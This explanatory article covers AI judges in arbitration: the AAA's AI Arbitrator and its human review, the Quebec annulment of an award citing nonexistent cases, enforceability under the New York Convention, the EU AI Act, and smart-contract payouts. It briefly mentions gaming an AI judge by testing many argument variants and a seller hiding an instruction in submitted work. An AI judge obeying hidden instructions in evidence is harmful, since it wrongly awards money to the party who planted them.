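The Chinese study suggests that better instructions can help more than extra judges. Sun and colleagues started with a model that matched the human verdict in 54% of cases. Adding written rules, a step-by-step method, a closer search of the evidence and guidance from past rulings together raised this by about 15 percentage points. Simulating a jury of 17 added just under 3 points, and the full jury processed about 17 times as much text as a single juror. All 17 jurors were the same model playing different characters, so a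 panel of different models might do better. *DRAssist* (2025), a smaller study of car-insurance and domain-name disputes, also found that a model was better at identifying the stronger side when it had to evaluate each argument before choosing a winner.

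## The AAA's AI Arbitrator: binding awards under human review

A company can also have a person check an AI judge's rulings before they take effect. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private arbitration in the United States, designed its AI Arbitrator this way. In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute, and courts enforce the decision, called an award. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The signed award is legally binding, but it doesn't transfer money automatically. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to get a court to enforce the award.

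### Nine weeks and 2,500 dollars

The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now also accepts commercial disputes of the same kind. Before this expansion, the law firm Hinckley Allen reported a limit of $25,000 per dispute and said the AAA planned to raise it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, do not themselves set a limit.

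A case has five steps:

1. The claimant describes the dispute and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the AI process.
2. The two sides take turns submitting arguments, evidence and legal sources, with ten business days for each turn.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal sources, and sets out a timeline and the main issues. The parties check the summaries and comment on them.
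4. The AI analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

If both sides use all their time, a case takes nine weeks plus the comment stage, or 11 weeks with a counterclaim. Most of that time is for the parties to write their submissions, so a faster model would hardly shorten the case. The fee is $2,500, which is 10% of a $25,000 claim but half of a $5,000 one, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. The claimant gets the fee back only if the other side refuses the AI process.

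Both sides must consent "to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision". They can consent in their original contract or after a dispute arises. If either side declines and their contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. Hinckley Allen warns that a company could put the AI process into a contract that the other side has to take or leave. A small subcontractor who needs the job may then have little choice but to consent.

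The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its *AI Arbitrator* delivers decisions 20 to 25% faster and costs 35 to 45% less than usual, and it attributes similar figures for construction cases to "early results". But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. That article was published in May and already contained the same percentages, so they can't originally have come from many finished cases. The AAA doesn't give a number of completed cases with the percentages.

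### How much does the reviewer change?

The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that an award isn't final until the human arbitrator has reviewed it, made any changes and signed it. The rules don't set a minimum time for this review or require the arbitrator to reach a view on the case before opening the draft. Arbitrators could therefore read every exhibit and rewrite the award from scratch or, if they are busy, read only the draft and sign it if it seems sensible.

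The AAA hasn't published how often its arbitrators change the outcome, though the law firm Travers Smith thinks parties would want to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. According to Hinckley Allen, the AAA monitors these changes to improve the system, and it wants the AI to match a human arbitrator's decision 75 to 85% of the time. At that rate, 15 to 25 of every 100 drafts would differ from what a human would have decided alone. If reviewers changed the outcome in only two of those, they would be accepting 13 to 23 drafts that they would have decided differently on their own.

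Those drafts wouldn't all be wrong, because competent arbitrators also disagree. The 75 to 85% target therefore means little unless we know how often two human arbitrators agree on the same file. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the AI was trained partly on over 1,500 construction awards. The AI may therefore also have learned the habits of the people who wrote those awards.

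A better test would have some arbitrators decide a set of old cases with the AI's draft and others decide the same cases without it. The AAA could also directly measure the share of wrong rulings that survive review by inserting mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Cost limits how careful the review can be. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator received $1,500 of it and normally charged $400 an hour, that would pay for less than four hours of work. That might be enough time to review one contract and a dozen emails, but not a thousand pages of invoices.

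The AI also chooses its own reviewer from the AAA's list of arbitrators, which stops either party from picking a sympathetic one. A party can object to a reviewer for bias or lack of diligence, and under the rules the AAA will then replace that person, apparently without first deciding whether the objection is justified. A party could abuse this to cause delay, but not to remove a reviewer who is about to rule against them, because nobody outside the AAA sees the draft.

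### What the parties can and can't correct

The comment stage should catch simple misreadings. If a contractor claims $18,000 for extra concrete and the summary lists $8,000, the contractor can point this out before the AI drafts an award. The comment stage does less against evidence tampering, because a summary can accurately report the contents of a forged delivery note. The other side has to spot the forgery and challenge it in its own submission.

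The parties can't correct the legal reasoning because they first see it in the signed award. They then have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Hinckley Allen notes that they can agree to an appeal before three arbitrators for certain errors of law or fact. The arbitrators' fees would rarely be worth paying for a $25,000 claim.

The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's technology to predict a decision from one party's documents. It is meant to help people decide whether to pursue a case, and it may well prevent some hopeless claims. But a contractor could also run ten versions of its argument and file the one that does best, as sellers can with a published AI judge. That version may still fail once the opponent replies, because the simulation doesn't include the other side's case. Human review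 adds some protection, since wording that works on the model won't necessarily persuade a person.

A small case can also be worth more than the sum in dispute. Hinckley Allen explains that American courts sometimes treat an arbitrator's findings as binding in later disputes between the same parties. Suppose a dispute over a $20,000 invoice depends on whether some concrete was defective, and the parties also have a $2 million claim over the same concrete. The finding in the small case could then decide much of the large one, which gives both sides a much stronger reason to manipulate the small case. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in their contract that the AI Arbitrator's findings apply only to the case in which they are made.

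### The Quebec award with invented cases

In April 2026 a Canadian judge set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had apparently let an AI write the reasons without checking them. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind (*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). The case did not involve the AAA, and the parties had not agreed to any use of AI.

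The Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns a residential care provider called Osman. In 2021 Osman asked a public health authority for back payments, later estimated at 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. The authority gave its final refusal that November. Their agreement allowed 90 days for a formal notice of disagreement, but Osman's trade association did not send one until August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

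The arbitrator's own analysis cited a scholarly article that nobody could find, and three court decisions and an arbitration award that don't exist. The court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator cited the nonexistent award about a deadline in a contract, but the nearest match was a labour tribunal's decision about a deadline in a statute. The arbitrator relied on no other authorities, since the remaining citations in the arbitrator's award only repeated the parties' arguments.

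Justice Martin Sheehan could not set the award aside just for a legal error, because courts in Quebec don't review the merits of an arbitration. They can intervene if the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision and reasons. Writing reasons is also part of deciding, since a judge who tries to justify a first impression sometimes finds it was mistaken. An arbitrator may use research assistants and software, but can't delegate the decision to them.

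The health authority objected that no expert evidence showed the arbitrator had used AI. Because every legal authority the arbitrator cited was fictitious, Sheehan found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to check the result. The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. No appeal appears to have been reported.

It is reasonable, but not conclusive, to infer from fake citations that an arbitrator delegated the decision to an AI. An arbitrator could decide the case alone, ask an AI to write up the reasons, and produce the same award. Another could let an AI decide everything, check that the citations are real, and leave no trace. The Quebec approach therefore detects delegation much more easily when the arbitrator is careless.

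The fake cases also may not have changed the result. Sheehan rejected Osman's separate argument that the 90-day limit was illegal, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted similar notice requirements. A careful arbitrator could have dismissed the claim by citing that real decision. Sheehan thought it was enough that a party could reasonably believe checking the cases would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that courts elsewhere sometimes require proof that the outcome would have been different, and Osman might have lost under that test.

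Sheehan expressly allowed that an award might stand if the AI played a minor part or a false citation didn't matter much. The judgment's general warnings about AI are less convincing than its treatment of the award. It describes computer programs as following a fixed logic towards a predetermined result, which fits an older benefits calculator better than a language model whose verdict can change between runs.

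The AAA's process avoids the main problem in Quebec because both parties agree to let the AI make a preliminary decision. But they also agree to human review, so an arbitrator who signs without reading would be breaking the agreed procedure too. The losing party would struggle to prove this because the rules bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses, and the parties never see the draft they would need to compare with the award. Their only evidence might be an invented case cited in the award.

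### Could a model make the award alone?

More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce arbitration awards from abroad. A court can refuse if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed, or if enforcement would violate its country's public policy. The Convention doesn't define "arbitrator" or mention machines.

The case for enforcing a model's award rests on consent. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* argues that although an arbitrator can't delegate a decision, the parties can choose to give part or all of it to an AI. A losing party who agreed to this could hardly complain that the agreed procedure wasn't followed, which would leave very few grounds for setting the award aside. It would also be odd to protect people's freedom to choose an eccentric human arbitrator but not a model they tested beforehand.

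Wolters Kluwer takes the opposite view, that an award must come from an independent human who has weighed the evidence and exercised discretion, which AI is "inherently incapable" of doing. That claim about ability is hard to reconcile with models that follow the law more consistently than some judges do. The legal objections are stronger. The UNCITRAL Model Law, on which many countries base their arbitration statutes, requires the arbitrators to sign the award, and French law lets only natural persons act as arbitrators in domestic cases. A court could therefore decide that a model's ruling isn't an award at all, and the winner then couldn't enforce it under the Convention. Kessler expects English courts to reach a similar conclusion.

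Consent is also weaker when one side writes the contract and picks the model. The Lemon experiment suggests a company could do this to its own advantage. The parties would at least need to know which model they were agreeing to. A court may be less willing to enforce such a clause against a consumer than against a construction company with lawyers.

The question remains open, and each country's courts will decide it for themselves. A winner might be able to enforce an award in one country but not in the one where the loser keeps their money. Even the AAA's human-signed awards have not yet been challenged in court, according to Hinckley Allen, though American law allows only narrow grounds for a challenge. A human signature is probably worth paying for if a party may need a foreign court to enforce the award.

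### High-risk under EU law

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it helps courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same classification covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under the Act, the people overseeing the system should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

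The Act makes an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks that don't significantly influence a decision. Software that only sorts exhibits by date would probably qualify, but a model that drafts the award probably would not. The Act can also apply to an American provider if people use the system's output in the EU.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. It is less clear how they would apply to an AI judge inside a smart contract. Its developer could argue that the model merely checks whether a condition was met, but that argument is weak if the two sides disagree about the work and the model's answer determines who gets paid.

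### When the money has already gone

The winner of an ordinary award may have to go to court to collect the money, whereas a smart contract pays automatically and leaves the loser to go to court to get it back. This greatly helps people who deserve to win. Suppose there are 100 rulings of 10,000 dollars each, ten of them wrong, and that without automatic payment, courts could make the losers pay only a quarter of what they owe on average. Automatic payment then gives the 90 rightful winners 675,000 dollars more in total. It costs the ten people who wrongly lost 75,000 dollars more in total, if they can't recover anything afterwards.

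The calculation favours automatic payment, but it assumes a fixed number of false claims. If cheats know they can collect at once and disappear, they will probably bring more false claims. Victims may also have a harder case to make than the usual creditor, because they need to show that the recipient has no right to the money even though both sides had agreed to let the model decide.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, a court or arbitrator can order a new transaction to return the money. Such an order works against a known company with a bank account, but it may be worthless against an anonymous wallet.

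The AAA helped launch a standard called the Legal Context Protocol, which could make recovery easier in deals between AI agents. Google, IBM and Circle are among the contributors. A company publishes its legal terms in a file on its website, and the parties link that file to a record of the transaction. This can help establish who authorised the deal and which country's law applies. A dishonest seller has no reason to publish such a file, so buyers would have to refuse to deal with sellers who don't publish one.

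*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, shows how hard it can be to undo an automated transaction even when both companies are known. In April 2017 a technical failure cut the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine off from outside prices. The trading firm B2C2's software then sold ether to other customers at about 10 bitcoins per ether, around 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

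The court ruled four to one for B2C2 because completed trades were irreversible under Quoine's terms. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, this argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known about the mistake. The programs always responded the same way to the same inputs, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the software. The programmer had set the 10-bitcoin price as a fallback for missing market data and had not expected to trade with anyone making a mistake.

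The case was about prices rather than verdicts, but it suggests that an escrow operator who takes money back because the AI judge paid the wrong seller may be breaching its own contract, unless the terms reserve that power. A buyer who sues the seller would be in a stronger position if the seller had hidden an instruction in the work, because that seller plainly knew what was happening. An honest seller who only benefited from the model's misreading could have a good argument for keeping the money.

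The majority's reasoning may not apply directly to language models. B2C2's programmer could work out in advance what the software would do, but a developer who writes a prompt often can't. A court would then have to decide whose knowledge counts, perhaps that of the person who chose the model or of the party who submitted the evidence.

### Pay now, argue later

The construction industry uses interim-binding adjudication as a compromise between final automatic payment and waiting for a court. A decision takes effect at once, but a court or arbitrator can later reach a different one. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* explains that this lets building work continue, and suggests that AI decisions could already be useful there. In the UK, a 1996 statute gives the parties to most construction contracts a right to such a decision, normally within 28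 days.

In adjudication, the money is paid immediately, whereas a disputed domain name isn't transferred for ten days after a ruling. An adjudicator's decision also differs from the AAA's award because a later court or arbitrator can decide the whole dispute afresh instead of only looking for procedural faults. A model that makes some mistakes is easier to accept if somebody can correct them.

The same article reports a test with 12 anonymised disputes in which an AI proposed a settlement within 10% of the real one every time. That is impressive, but the writer runs an experimental AI dispute service and had refined the prompts carefully, possibly on the same cases. A settlement also reflects what each side would accept, which isn't always what they were owed.

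The compromise depends on recovering money that was wrongly paid. In the bad market study example, a final ruling by a judge with a 10% error rate costs the buyer 1,000 dollars on average. If a later hearing recovers 80% of wrong payments, the average loss falls to 200 dollars, plus the cost of that hearing. If the seller is anonymous and the buyer recovers only 5%, the average loss is still 950 dollars. The arrangement suits construction companies much better than strangers with new wallets, because construction companies usually know each other's names and addresses and often have other payments outstanding between them.

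A smart contract could reduce the risk by paying in two parts. It might release 7,000 dollars as soon as the model approves the study and hold the other 3,000 for 60 days. An honest seller would get most of the money quickly. If the buyer proves within the 60 days that the interviews were invented, the buyer would get at least 3,000 dollars back, even if the seller has vanished. The right split depends on how easy the seller is to find.

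The AAA's rules let the parties choose a non-binding award, which could serve as a first stage. They could agree to split the escrow according to that award and let another arbitrator decide the dispute later. The rules bar either side from using a non-binding award as evidence in other proceedings, so the second arbitrator would start without the AI's conclusions. The same ban would make it hard to ask a court to enforce the interim payment, which is another reason to have the money in escrow from the start. The first stage alone would cost $2,500, so the arrangement would make sense only for fairly large claims.
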